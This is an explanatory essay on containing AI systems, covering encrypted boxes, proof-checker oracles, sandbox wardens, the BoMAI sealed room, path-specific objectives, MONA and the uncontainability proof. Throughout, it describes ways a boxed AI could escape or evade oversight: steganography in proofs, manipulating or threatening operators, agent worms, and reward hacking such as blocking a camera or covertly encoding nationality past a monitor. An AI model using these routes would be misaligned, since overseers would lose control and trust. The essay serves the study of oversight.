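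The design also makes the AI less useful. *Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, acknowledges that people can no longer ask whatever they like or hold long discussions to clarify terms. For example, the group can ask which of fifty drugs to try but cannot ask for the reasons behind the answer.

### A box made of encryption

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2010 to contain an AI with fully homomorphic encryption. Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* describes this as a way for someone without the secret key to compute with encrypted data. The result is also encrypted, so the person doing the computation never learns what the data were.

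Christiano imagined people who have an AI they do not trust and want it to design one they can trust. The scheme works as follows:

1. The operators encrypt the AI's program and all its data, and run it in that form.
2. The AI writes the code of a new AI, which is also encrypted.
3. The operators destroy the first AI. They then run a safety test on the encrypted code and decrypt one bit, which tells them whether the code passed.
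4. If it passed, they run the new AI, still encrypted, and decrypt only what it outputs.

While the first AI runs, nobody without the key can tell its computation from that of a harmless program. If the AI could send a detectable signal, even through heat or radio noise, people could use that signal to tell the two apart, which would break the encryption. Unlike a list of cables, this argument also covers channels that the builders never thought of.

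However, the scheme needs an automatic safety test, which Christiano assumed researchers would have. If the test has a loophole, a clever AI may find it, and the operators will run whatever got through. For other uses, he suggested questions with a single correct answer that a computer can verify. The operators would see the answer only if it passed, so the AI could not choose among several acceptable answers, as it could when asked to design a drug.

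The encryption depends on a certain mathematical problem being too hard to solve in practice. People who rely on it assume that the AI inside is no better at solving that problem than they expect. Christiano also pointed out that a computer using the secret key gives off some radiation, from which a powerful AI might recover the key.

The extra computation is a more immediate obstacle. *FHE Can't Save Us*, a post that argues against cryptographic boxes, estimates that they need 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the normal amount of computation. A calculation that now takes a day would take about three to 2,700 years. In the post's example, multiplying two encrypted numbers takes about nine seconds instead of nanoseconds, which suggests that some operations slow down by a factor in the billions. The post predicts that the overall factor would still be 10 to 100 even after several breakthroughs in algorithms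 and chips, and few companies would accept that voluntarily.

The author also fears that whoever holds the key would have the power to decide whether to release a superintelligent AI. Several parties could each hold part of the key, so that a minimum number would have to agree. But having them share the computation as well would multiply the amount of computation required by about another hundred.

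### Answers that nobody has to trust

People do not need to trust the author of an answer they can check for themselves, such as the prime factors of a large number. Mathematical proofs extend this to much harder questions, because a program called a proof checker can check each step of a proof. The checker can be much simpler than whoever wrote the proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had used to show that other computing problems are hard. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three terms. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of values to choose. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation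 came with a proof checked by the widely used proof checker Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

People had written down the hypothesis long before any AI worked on it, so a very narrow channel could have delivered the main result. A group could give a boxed AI the formal statement, run the checker inside the box, and let out only one of three messages (proved, refuted or undecided), which takes less than two bits. Researchers would have learned from "refuted" alone that many results had lost their support.

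OpenAI did not use such a channel. It released the proof as well as the verdict, so other researchers could study the method. The episode therefore did not test a boxed AI, but it is good evidence that an answer people can check is valuable, and that the verdict alone would have been valuable too.

A proof checker also requires people to read the formal statement and make sure it means what they think it does. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release with a file that lists the twelve main results and the axioms behind them. Someone checking whether the formal version matches the mathematics has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

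If people read the proof, an AI could hide a message in unnecessary steps, and the proof would still be correct. The group could keep the proof inside the box and release only the verdict, or have another program remove the unnecessary steps. It would also have to guard against a flaw in the checker, for example by running a second checker written by different people.

This method works only for questions people can state precisely. Nobody can yet write a formal statement that a new drug will do patients more good than harm over ten years. The drug group could ask for a proof that a molecule has a certain shape or binds to a certain protein in a simulation, but someone would still have to judge what that means for a patient.

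### True answers that do harm

A correct answer can be dangerous because it is correct. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government had said a few days earlier that AI companies' discoveries affected some systems in current use.

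A weakness in a cipher is easy to check without trusting whoever found it, by running the attack and seeing whether it recovers the secret key. But being easy to check also makes the answer more useful to criminals, and confirming that it is true does not show what people will do with it. Strictly limiting the answer's length would not solve the problem either, since even one bit confirming that a particular cipher is breakable would help attackers choose a target.

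The companies said in their statement that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop attacks. Restricting access draws a boundary around people, but the list of those people is short enough to write down and enforce. A narrow boundary can therefore include people if the builders can name them. It would still not cover everyone who relies on the cryptography and could be harmed if the findings leaked.

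The findings are also a reason not to rely too heavily on an encrypted box, because the AI inside might know of a weakness that its operators have not found.

### Green's assessment of sandboxing

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) considers how well sandboxes can contain the agents that companies actually build. He writes that many security specialists think AI companies only need better infrastructure, but many alignment researchers disagree. They think no sandbox will hold a sufficiently intelligent agent, so the only way forward is to make sure it does not want to do harm.

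Green agrees with the security specialists that the companies have not done containment properly, and he says this means nobody can really tell whether the models or the infrastructure are at fault. But he doubts that better sandboxes will be enough, because agents need information to be useful. He compares a sandbox to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate, through which visitors and packages constantly pass. The walls force everything through the gate, but the guards still have to search it all.

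No human could read everything that agents send and receive, so Green expects companies to use other AI models as wardens. A warden would have to be trustworthy and have at least some fraction of the intelligence of the model it guards. He thinks this brings back the alignment problem, because people who cannot build a model they trust will not get much further by sandboxing one. He cites one case but warns against reading too much into it. The evaluation group METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to review transcripts of agents that had broken into another company's systems, and its analysts found that Sol often uncritically adopted the agent's point of view.

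Proof checkers are a counterexample to the idea that a warden must be nearly as intelligent as its prisoner. The proof checker Lean has almost no intelligence, yet it can reject a false proof from an AI that is better at mathematics than any human. An even simpler program can check whether an AI's answer is on a list of fifty permitted ones. Green's argument is much stronger for an agent that browses the web, writes code and sends messages, because nobody has a mechanical test for whether all of those actions are harmless.

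Green also quotes an anonymous engineer on OpenAI's agent security team, whose account weakens the premise that builders can work from a short list. A model in training may need hundreds of tools, and thousands of researchers keep building and changing the environments where it uses them. Any of those changes can undermine the assumptions behind an environment's security. The engineers can still write the list, but it is long and may be out of date within a day.

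Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful. They believe known methods would have prevented the break-in whose transcripts METR reviewed, and they are cautiously optimistic that control methods can keep pace if companies and governments invest enough in them. They agree with Green that securing agents is not yet a solved problem. They think companies would achieve more by spending additional money on control than on alignment.

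Green's last concern is that an agent could obey the wrong person without leaving its sandbox. Meta's personal agent Muse runs in a container without access to its user's passwords, and a separate component outside the container decides which actions to allow. Green admires the design but still expects a worm, a message that makes each agent carry out an attack and pass the message on. It could spread between agents through email and shared documents, using only connections that their builders had approved. A boundary that only lists approved connections would not stop the worm, because the harm comes from the messages sent over them. Builders would also need to limit what each agent may do in response to a message.

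### RAND's hypothesis about a superintelligent agent

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, a report for the research institute RAND, Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater hypothesize that reliable safeguards are feasible even against an AI far more intelligent than people. They do not expect perfect containment, but they argue that limits on computation, information and the manipulation of matter apply to any intelligence. Engineers can therefore use these limits to build defences that deny an AI its objectives, delay it or expose it.

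In the main example, Alice and Bob want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to intercept. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and use encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they turn to a one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key of the same length that they never use again. Without the key, every message of that length is equally possible. If the secret is ten bits long, AIvan has 1,024 candidates and no way to prefer one of them, however intelligent it is.

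The one-time pad places a real limit on intelligence, but it protects a secret from an AI that is trying to learn it. A boxed AI poses a different problem, because people want to read what it writes. If AIvan wrote the message, Bob would decrypt it and read exactly what AIvan had written. The example therefore supports keeping passwords and weapons out of an AI's reach much more than it supports reading the AI's advice.

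Vermeer and Heitzenrater consider that an AI could get around the defences through people. They expect attempts at persuasion to be uncertain and to risk detection, and they suggest requiring several people to approve an action or to combine their parts of a secret. Suppose an AI has a one in ten chance of persuading each of three guards. If the guards decide independently, it has a one in 1,000 chance of persuading all three. But an argument that works on one guard may well work on the others, and guards who talk to each other can pass it on. Even if the guards do decide independently, an AI that makes 1,000 independent attempts to persuade all three has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The benefit of requiring several people therefore depends on keeping them apart and stopping the AI after a few failures.

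Critics can also point out that human attackers have crossed air gaps, most famously with the Stuxnet worm, so a superintelligent AI might too. That is a good reason not to rely on an air gap alone, but it does not weaken the mathematical security of a one-time pad, which fails only if someone mishandles or reveals the key.

A broader objection is that defenders may need an equally capable AI. *Option control*, an essay on limiting what an AI can do rather than what it wants, examines the view that only a superintelligent agent could stop another from gaining a decisive advantage. If that is right, the safeguards depend on whether people can trust the defending agent, much as Green's sandbox depends on its warden. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their position as a hypothesis that security engineers and AI researchers still have to test.

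Any such defence would have to be in place early. In a separate paper, Vermeer examined what people could do about a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. He concluded that existing technical tools were unlikely to be reliable or effective, and that some would also severely disrupt essential services.

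## A mathematical model that seals the operator in with the AI

The wide-boundary argument leads to a regress, because each person inside the boundary can affect others outside it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes to stop the regress by sealing one operator in a room with the AI and arranging the AI's rewards so that nothing it causes after she leaves can increase them. The design is called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, where "myopic" means that the AI optimizes only for the near future.

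BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, an AI that learns to choose actions that bring it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues worry that a very capable one would first seek power over anyone who might interfere, then seize control of whatever supplies its rewards. They wanted to prove that a generally intelligent AI could lack the motive to do this.

### The room and the door

At each step, the AI displays a text on a screen. The operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts m steps, and the AI chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

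r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, and so on. Rewards in later episodes count for nothing.

The operator can leave early by pressing a button. Before the door opens, the computer ends the episode and enters a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator comes in and begins it, which locks the door again. The argument that the AI has no use for the outside world then runs as follows:

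1. The AI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, it has received all the rewards it will get for that episode.
4. Therefore, no effect on the outside world can increase the rewards it is trying to maximise.

Suppose an episode has ten steps and the operator gives the AI a reward of 0.7 at each, for a total of 7. If she opens the door after step six, the AI loses the last four rewards and ends with 4.2. Even if it had persuaded her to release a copy of it on the internet, and the copy took over every computer on Earth, its total would still be 4.2.

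The AI can still have a reason to end an episode early. If a thrilling answer earned it 1 at each of the first six steps and then made the operator rush to her laboratory, it would collect 6, more than the 5 it would get from ten rewards of 0.5. But the AI would gain from her excitement inside the room, not from anything she did in the laboratory.

The door rule can also make the AI give bad advice. Michael Cohen invited criticism of an early draft in a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019). In response, the computer scientist Wei Dai imagined an operator who describes her symptoms and asks whether she needs emergency treatment. If the AI answers "yes", she leaves and it loses the rest of its rewards, so it would answer "no" even if she were seriously ill. One suggestion in a later comment was to let the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode whenever she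 likes, which would remove the AI's reason to keep her there. Cohen agreed that this would work.

The operator is in the room to score types of work that no program can score, such as a research proposal. Cohen and colleagues write that having a human in the loop "is not a safety measure". For simpler tasks, a program could give the rewards with no one in the room.

### How the AI learns about its world

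BoMAI starts with a huge collection of world-models, each of which predicts what the operator will type and what reward she will give after any sequence of actions. It assigns each model a starting probability and updates these probabilities from what it observes. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model and follows the plan that would earn the most reward if that model were true.

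The AI also has to try unfamiliar actions, or it might never discover better ones. During some episodes, a second person, the mentor, chooses all of the AI's actions. The probability of such an episode is the smaller of 1 and η × IG, where IG is the amount of information the AI expects to gain and η is a constant that its builders set. Cohen explained in the forum discussion that the AI doesn't explore by itself because a sufficiently curious AI would have to try killing everyone to check whether that raised its reward.

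The AI begins with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the probability that the AI calls on the mentor falls to zero, and that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the collection of world-models includes a true one.

### Why a good causal diagram is not enough

The influence diagrams of Everitt and colleagues help show the room's effect. In BoMAI's diagram, no path of arrows leads from an action to the outside world and back to a reward in the same episode, so the AI has no incentive to control anything outside. But the AI plans with its own world-model, which may not match the diagram.

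Cohen and colleagues give an example of how the two could differ. The computer stores the operator's rewards in its memory. The reward could be the number the operator types in one world-model and the number the memory holds in another. Both models make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, so the AI's experience gives it no reason to prefer the first.

An AI that adopted the second model might try to trick the operator so that, once outside, she would start a process that altered the memory. In the ten-step example, changing all ten stored rewards to 1 would raise the total from 7 to 10. The AI would have a motive to influence the outside world, even though the diagram shows none. The plan would be bound to fail, but the AI would still have this motive because it would be acting on its mistaken model.

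### A penalty for using memory

The remedy is to make the AI initially sceptical of world-models that simulate the outside world during an episode. Cohen and colleagues represent each world-model as a Turing machine, a mathematical description of a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. Each machine has two working tapes. One is limited to ℓ cells, and the machine can move along it during an episode. The other is unlimited, but the machine can move along it only between episodes.

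The machine has to output each reward during the episode. A model in which the reward depends on the AI's effects on the outside world therefore has to compute those effects during the episode, using the limited tape. A model in which the reward is whatever the operator types can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, then use the unlimited tape to compute what happened while the door was open.

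In the journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), the memory that a model uses during an episode is

Space = ℓ + log₂ S

where S is the number of internal states the machine can be in. The model's starting probability includes the factor β^Space, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 1/2, a model that needs ten extra cells starts with its probability divided by 1,024. If β is 1/10, the same ten cells divide it by ten billion.

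A model can overcome this handicap by predicting better than its rivals. But if two models predict equally well, further experience doesn't change their relative weight, and the handicap remains. The penalty is meant to settle the choice between the number typed and the number stored, which experience cannot settle.

### The theorem and its assumption

To state what they want to prove, Cohen and colleagues define what it means for a model to represent a feature of the world, such as the number the operator types. The rewards the model predicts must have the same probabilities as that feature under every possible sequence of actions. A world-model is benign if it represents a feature that does not depend on any outside event caused by the AI's actions in that episode. The number the operator types meets this condition, but the number in the computer's memory next week does not, because someone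 outside could have changed it by then.

"Benign" has a narrow meaning here. An AI with a benign model can still plan to deceive the operator, since her opinion and her typing are both inside the room. Wei Dai objected to the word for this reason, and Cohen replaced it with "unambitious" in the work's title.

The proof rests on the Space Requirements Assumption. It holds that any world-model that is not benign, but predicts accurately enough, uses more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate one. The intuition is that simulating the room and part of the outside world takes more memory than simulating the room alone. Given this assumption, the Eventual Benignity theorem is

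lim (β → 0) P[from some episode onwards, every model the AI chooses is benign] = 1

In words, the builders can bring the probability as close to 1 as they like by making the memory penalty severe enough. The proof combines three facts:

1. After enough episodes, the model that the AI chooses predicts almost perfectly. Hutter had proved this in earlier work.
2. With a severe enough penalty, the AI very probably stops choosing models that use more memory than a true one.
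3. By assumption, a model that predicts almost perfectly and is not benign uses more memory than a true one.

If the AI kept choosing models that were not benign, those models would eventually have to be accurate and use no more memory than the true model, which the third fact rules out.

The second fact takes the most work to prove. The models that use too much memory might, by luck, predict better than the true one for a while. Hutter's result implies that the chance of their being ahead by a factor of c infinitely often is at most 1/c. Cohen and colleagues therefore choose β so small that the true model starts with more than c times the probability of all these models combined. If c is 1,000, the chance that such models rank first infinitely often is at most 0.1%.

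In practice, the builders would not know how small to make β, because that depends on how much memory a true model of the room and its operator would need. A very small β also penalizes correct models that are detailed, so the AI would need more experience before it accepted one.

### Ten control tasks

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence that larger environments take more memory to model. They used a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of test problems in which programs learn to balance poles, land spacecraft or make simulated robots walk. For each of ten tasks, they picked the program with the smallest neural network among those that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and the task's size by how many numbers describe its state.

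The networks are generally wider for larger tasks. The network for a task with two numbers was 20 units wide, the one for a task with six was 64, and those for the two largest tasks, with 24 numbers each, were 400 and 1,600. But the narrowest network, at 8 units, was for a task with three numbers. Something other than the count of numbers also matters, since the networks for the two largest tasks differ fourfold in width. The task with the 1,600-unit network is a harder version of the other, in which the simulated robot has to cross obstacles.

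This is weak support, and Cohen and colleagues do not claim it settles the matter. The widths are those that hobbyists and researchers happened to use, and they may be far larger than the tasks require. The networks also learned to act well, which is different from predicting the environment. Most importantly, the tasks are separate problems, while the assumption compares a room with the same room plus part of the world around it. Cohen and colleagues suggest testing pairs of environments in which one contains the other, but found no existing data of that kind.

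The assumption could also fail in a way that such tests would miss. It requires a model to be accurate only about the actions the AI actually takes. A model could save memory by representing all other actions crudely, and use that memory to simulate some small part of the outside world. It might then need no more memory than a perfectly accurate model, yet not be benign. Cohen and colleagues assume without proof that this doesn't happen.

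### Before the limit

The theorem does not give the number of episodes before the AI's models become benign. It could be a hundred or a trillion, so the proof does not rule out a dangerous plan in the third episode.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem in the forum discussion. He thought safety in the limit was easier to achieve than Cohen made it sound, as long as nothing goes irreversibly wrong first. One comment, about an earlier version of the design, explained why. Whenever a bad model makes the AI do something that a good model would not, the bad model has predicted a benefit that fails to appear, so it loses probability. It can therefore cause such actions only a finite number of times, even without a memory penalty. Cohen replied that he wanted a proof that did not rely on the AI trying dangerous plans and learning from their failure. The memory penalty is an attempt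 to avoid that reliance, but the theorem still allows bad plans early on.

Cohen and colleagues offer an informal argument about the early period. They expect the AI to learn quickly that its rewards stop when the door opens early, and they suggest teaching it this repeatedly during the episodes in which the mentor chooses its actions. Because the AI never observes the outside world directly, it would probably learn this long before it knew enough to make elaborate plans there. They concede that some readers will find this unconvincing. An AI already trained on a large amount of human writing, as today's language models are, would know a great deal about the outside world when the first episode began.

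BoMAI also cannot be built. Its collection of world-models must include one that simulates the entire world, and the AI has to compare that model with countless others. To choose a plan from just 1,000 possible texts at each of ten steps, it would have to compare 10³⁰ sequences. Cohen expected a practical version to use shortcuts, such as examining only the most promising sequences, and said that researchers would have to check whether each shortcut preserved the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues compare their work to minimax, a simple theoretical method for playing games perfectly that came long before programs could play chess or Go well.

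### What can happen to the operator

BoMAI earns reward by convincing the operator, so its answers need to be correct only as far as she can recognise mistakes. If the drug group used this room, the operator would have to give the reward before she could make the compound, so the AI would earn the most reward by proposing whichever recipe impressed her most.

Cohen and colleagues think people can fix deception by trial and error, because an AI with no aims outside the room will not use deception to take over the world. When an answer turns out to be wrong, a better-informed team can go back in, hear a new proposal, and then ask the AI in another episode for the best argument against it. Wei Dai replied that the AI would shape this counterargument to be convincing too, so the team would need an argument against that, and so on. The number of possible exchanges grows exponentially.

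In one variant, two AIs in the room argue opposite sides of a question while the operator judges. Both lose if the door opens before they finish, so neither gains by trying to settle the debate through events outside the room. The variant works only if people can more easily spot a false argument when the other AI is attacking it.

Another variant rewards the AI for improving the operator's predictions. At the end of an episode, the operator states her probability p that some event will happen. The AI's score is log p if it happens and log(1 − p) if it does not. With natural logarithms, the AI scores about −0.11 if she was 90% sure of the correct outcome and about −0.69 if she was only 50% sure. The AI cannot raise its score just by sounding persuasive, because the score falls if she becomes confident of something false. The AI chooses its answers using its own forecast of the outcome and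 treats the outcome as something its answers cannot change.

Some tasks need no human judge. Cohen suggested that the AI could propose a protein, and automatic equipment could make it, measure some property and return a reward. This would suit the drug group better than an operator's opinion, but it would put a working laboratory inside the sealed room. Cohen noted that the room's walls should then be re-examined.

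The AI could also threaten to harm the outside world unless the operator gives it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues doubt that this would work, because the AI can act outside only through her. She could defeat the threat by doing nothing once she leaves. But doing nothing would be hard, since she has to go home eventually and may not know which of her ordinary actions would carry out the threat.

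Wei Dai thought the AI would probably manipulate the operator. He put the chance at more than 90% that, with long enough episodes and answers, the best way to earn reward would be something like hypnosis, or talking her into a world view that made her generous to the AI. Cohen suggested adding a second operator who watches the first for signs of manipulation and whose only power is to end the episode.

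### What the operator carries out

The operator eventually leaves with everything the AI has told her. The AI has no motive to influence what she does next, but she may still cause harm with what she learned. Wei Dai's main fear was that she would come out with bad but extremely persuasive ideas and spread them. The AI would have chosen those ideas because they pleased her, without intending their effect on anyone else.

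Cohen accepted that nobody can rule out such side effects, since they are the only reason for using the AI. But he argued that surprising outcomes are much less likely when nothing is aiming for them. An AI whose goal was to spread a destructive ideology would probably succeed, whereas an AI whose goal was to be liked by one person would have to produce such an ideology by chance. He compared the situation to the first nuclear reactions, when people were right to ask whether unprecedented temperatures might ignite the atmosphere.

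Cohen's argument is stronger for catastrophes that need careful planning than for ordinary harm. Releasing a dangerous AI takes many coordinated steps, which are unlikely to happen by accident. But an AI could propose a toxic drug without planning to, because many impressive-looking molecules are toxic. BoMAI therefore deals with only part of the wide-boundary argument. It gives the AI no reason to steer the world through the operator, but what she does with its answers can still harm people outside.

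### Vacuum, concrete and dynamite

The argument about incentives also depends on the room staying sealed. If a signal could escape during an episode, someone outside might break in and change the episode's remaining rewards. The AI would then gain from influencing the outside world.

Cohen and colleagues sketch a room to prevent this, and estimate that a nation or a large company could afford it. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded, in order, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and another concrete box with a Faraday cage, a conducting shell that blocks radio signals. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, where she can see the screen but cannot reach the machine. She types by blocking laser beams with her hand.

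Blocking one particular beam ends the episode, fills the vacuums with air and unlocks the doors. If the pressure in either vacuum rises at any other time, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much less dangerous than a coal miner's.

They assume that information can travel only through vibrations in matter, pieces of matter, light or gravitational waves. Vibrations are the hardest to stop, because something solid has to hold up the glass box. They propose weakening the vibrations along this support and then adding enough random noise to mask the rest. They also consider neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. Detectors outside could in theory locate the operator by the neutrinos her body blocks, but a person blocks only about one every few years.

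In the forum discussion, one commenter did not trust the design to hold a superintelligent AI, pointing out that the computer needs power and the operator needs cooling and fresh air. Cohen answered that the builders could put the power supply in the inner wall and cap the power it draws, put ice on the floor for cooling, and give the operator an oxygen tank. Measurements of leaks from isolated computers show how much such details matter.

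The commenter's deeper objection was that people can prove an escape is impossible only under some theory of physics, and a superintelligent AI may understand physics better than they do. Cohen replied that he could still assign a high probability to a specific claim, such as that a person or computer with a known supply of energy cannot send information by any unlisted means. He did not see relying on such a claim as trying to outsmart the AI. His reply is reasonable for the energy a body can produce in an hour, but the high probability is a judgement about physics and is not part of the mathematical proof.

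The commenter then argued that the box does not need to be secure if the AI does not want to leave it, and that an AI that cannot leave does not need to be safe, although it will not be very useful. The commenter thought BoMAI fell under the first case, because the AI would find it easier to manipulate the operator into giving full rewards than to break out. On this view, everyone else is safe because the operator can be manipulated, and making her harder to manipulate would make escape relatively more attractive.

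Cohen disagreed, saying that the safety comes from the AI having no goals outside the box, which is true only if the box is secure. This answers the dilemma, because the walls are the reason BoMAI does not want to leave. It also makes a flaw in the walls more serious than in an ordinary prison, because the flaw would give BoMAI a motive to escape as well as the means, while a prisoner already has the motive.

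### Leaving part of an AI's influence out of its score

In 2022 Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed path-specific objectives, which are meant to remove an AI's reasons for influencing people without sealing the operator in a room. They start from a causal diagram and mark some part of the world as delicate, meaning that the AI should not use it as a means to an end. The operator's opinions could be one such part. They train the AI only on the effects of its actions that reach the score without passing through the delicate part.

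One way to do this is to calculate the score as if the delicate part had developed without the AI's influence. Suppose the AI can offer a good molecule with a plain description, or a worse one with a brilliant sales pitch. The good molecule would earn 6 and the worse one 8. If the score is instead based on the opinion the operator would have had without the AI's influence, the good molecule still earns 6 but the worse one earns only 4. An AI trained on the original scores learns to make the pitch, while one trained on the recalculated scores learns to offer the better molecule.

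Someone has to know enough about causes and effects to calculate the second pair, which is hard when the delicate part is a person's mind. The AI may still change her opinion as a side effect. The method therefore suits things that an AI is unlikely to damage unless it tries to.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method that is closer to BoMAI. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. BoMAI ignores rewards after the current episode, while an AI trained with MONA ignores rewards after the current step. An overseer makes up for this short-sightedness by judging how useful each action will be later. The AI learns to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

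r(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The AI can still learn long plans, but only plans whose individual steps look good to the overseer in advance.

MONA is meant to prevent what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI takes several actions that together earn high reward in a way its makers would not want. They use the diagrams of Everitt and colleagues to prove that ordinary training gives an AI an incentive to control all later situations and rewards, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the current ones. The current rewards still include the overseer's approval, so the AI can gain by making an action look better than it is.

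They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward if the tests were correct and another if the code passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned lower rewards during training, but its code did better on the separate tests.

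The second experiment used made-up loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A second model acted as a monitor and penalised any mention of nationality.

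Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally, but called the same finances worrying when the teacher was English. Its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without knowing nationality, and they became much worse when the researchers swapped the nationalities. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without that information, and swapping nationalities made no difference. The monitor read every word but hardly ever objected to either model, so it missed this small example of a covert channel that an AI developed during training.

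The third experiment was a simple grid in which a program pushes boxes into a hole. The program gains 1 point per box and loses 0.01 points per move. It is meant to deliver one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the program first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both. If delivering one box takes 10 moves and blocking the camera to deliver both takes 30, the program scores 0.9 for the first and 1.7 for the second. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the program trained with MONA did not.

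MONA stops working if the overseer's approval depends on how a step turns out. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and based the approval on whether the copy decided correctly. The model again learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of its rewrites, this time to influence the copy's decision. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step seems sensible without seeing its outcome.

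Because of that requirement, an AI trained this way will not learn good plans that nobody understands in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones. They also warn that MONA removes only the incentive that training creates. A model that acquired unwanted aims in some other way could still pursue them.

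For the drug group, MONA could prevent one type of manipulation. An AI trained on the laboratory's results might first recommend an easy test and later propose a molecule that passes it without being any good. With MONA, the AI would gain nothing by recommending the easy test unless the operator already thought it was a good idea. But it could still win her approval for a bad molecule with one persuasive answer. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve this problem and advise overseers to divide the work into steps small enough to judge accurately.

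## Whether an AI's harmlessness can be proved

Cohen and colleagues' proof concerns an AI's motives and assumes that modelling more of the world takes more memory. A proof that an AI will not harm anyone would be far more useful, because the AI's operators could then let it out of the room. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues showed in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no general method can decide which programs are harmless. Other researchers want to require a proof of safety before anyone runs a powerful AI.

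### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture stops only if the conjecture is false. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Suppose a checker always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist.

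### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues consider a machine that runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world, and then acts on the result. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs a function, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly answers "true" or "false". The proof that there is no such function runs as follows:

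1. Suppose that Harm exists.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, runs a routine that is certain to harm people.
3. Running T harms nobody, because T has no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T stops.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

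The proof works for any definition of harm, as long as at least one routine meets it. Henry Gordon Rice had proved a more general theorem in 1953, which covers every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

To apply the result to a superintelligent AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the AI can run any program a computer can run and can do at least one harmful thing. They conclude that no program can solve the containment problem. Their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used the same proof to claim that containment is impossible. The journal version claims only that "total containment" is impossible.

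### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program. Neither more computing power nor a cleverer AI as the checker would change this. But people can prove things about particular programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes. Its behaviour is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people have proved Pythagoras' theorem.

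Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted types of program, such as those that schedule trains, but they think an AI able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. CSER answers that builders could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs. Today's coding agents, however, write and run arbitrary programs.

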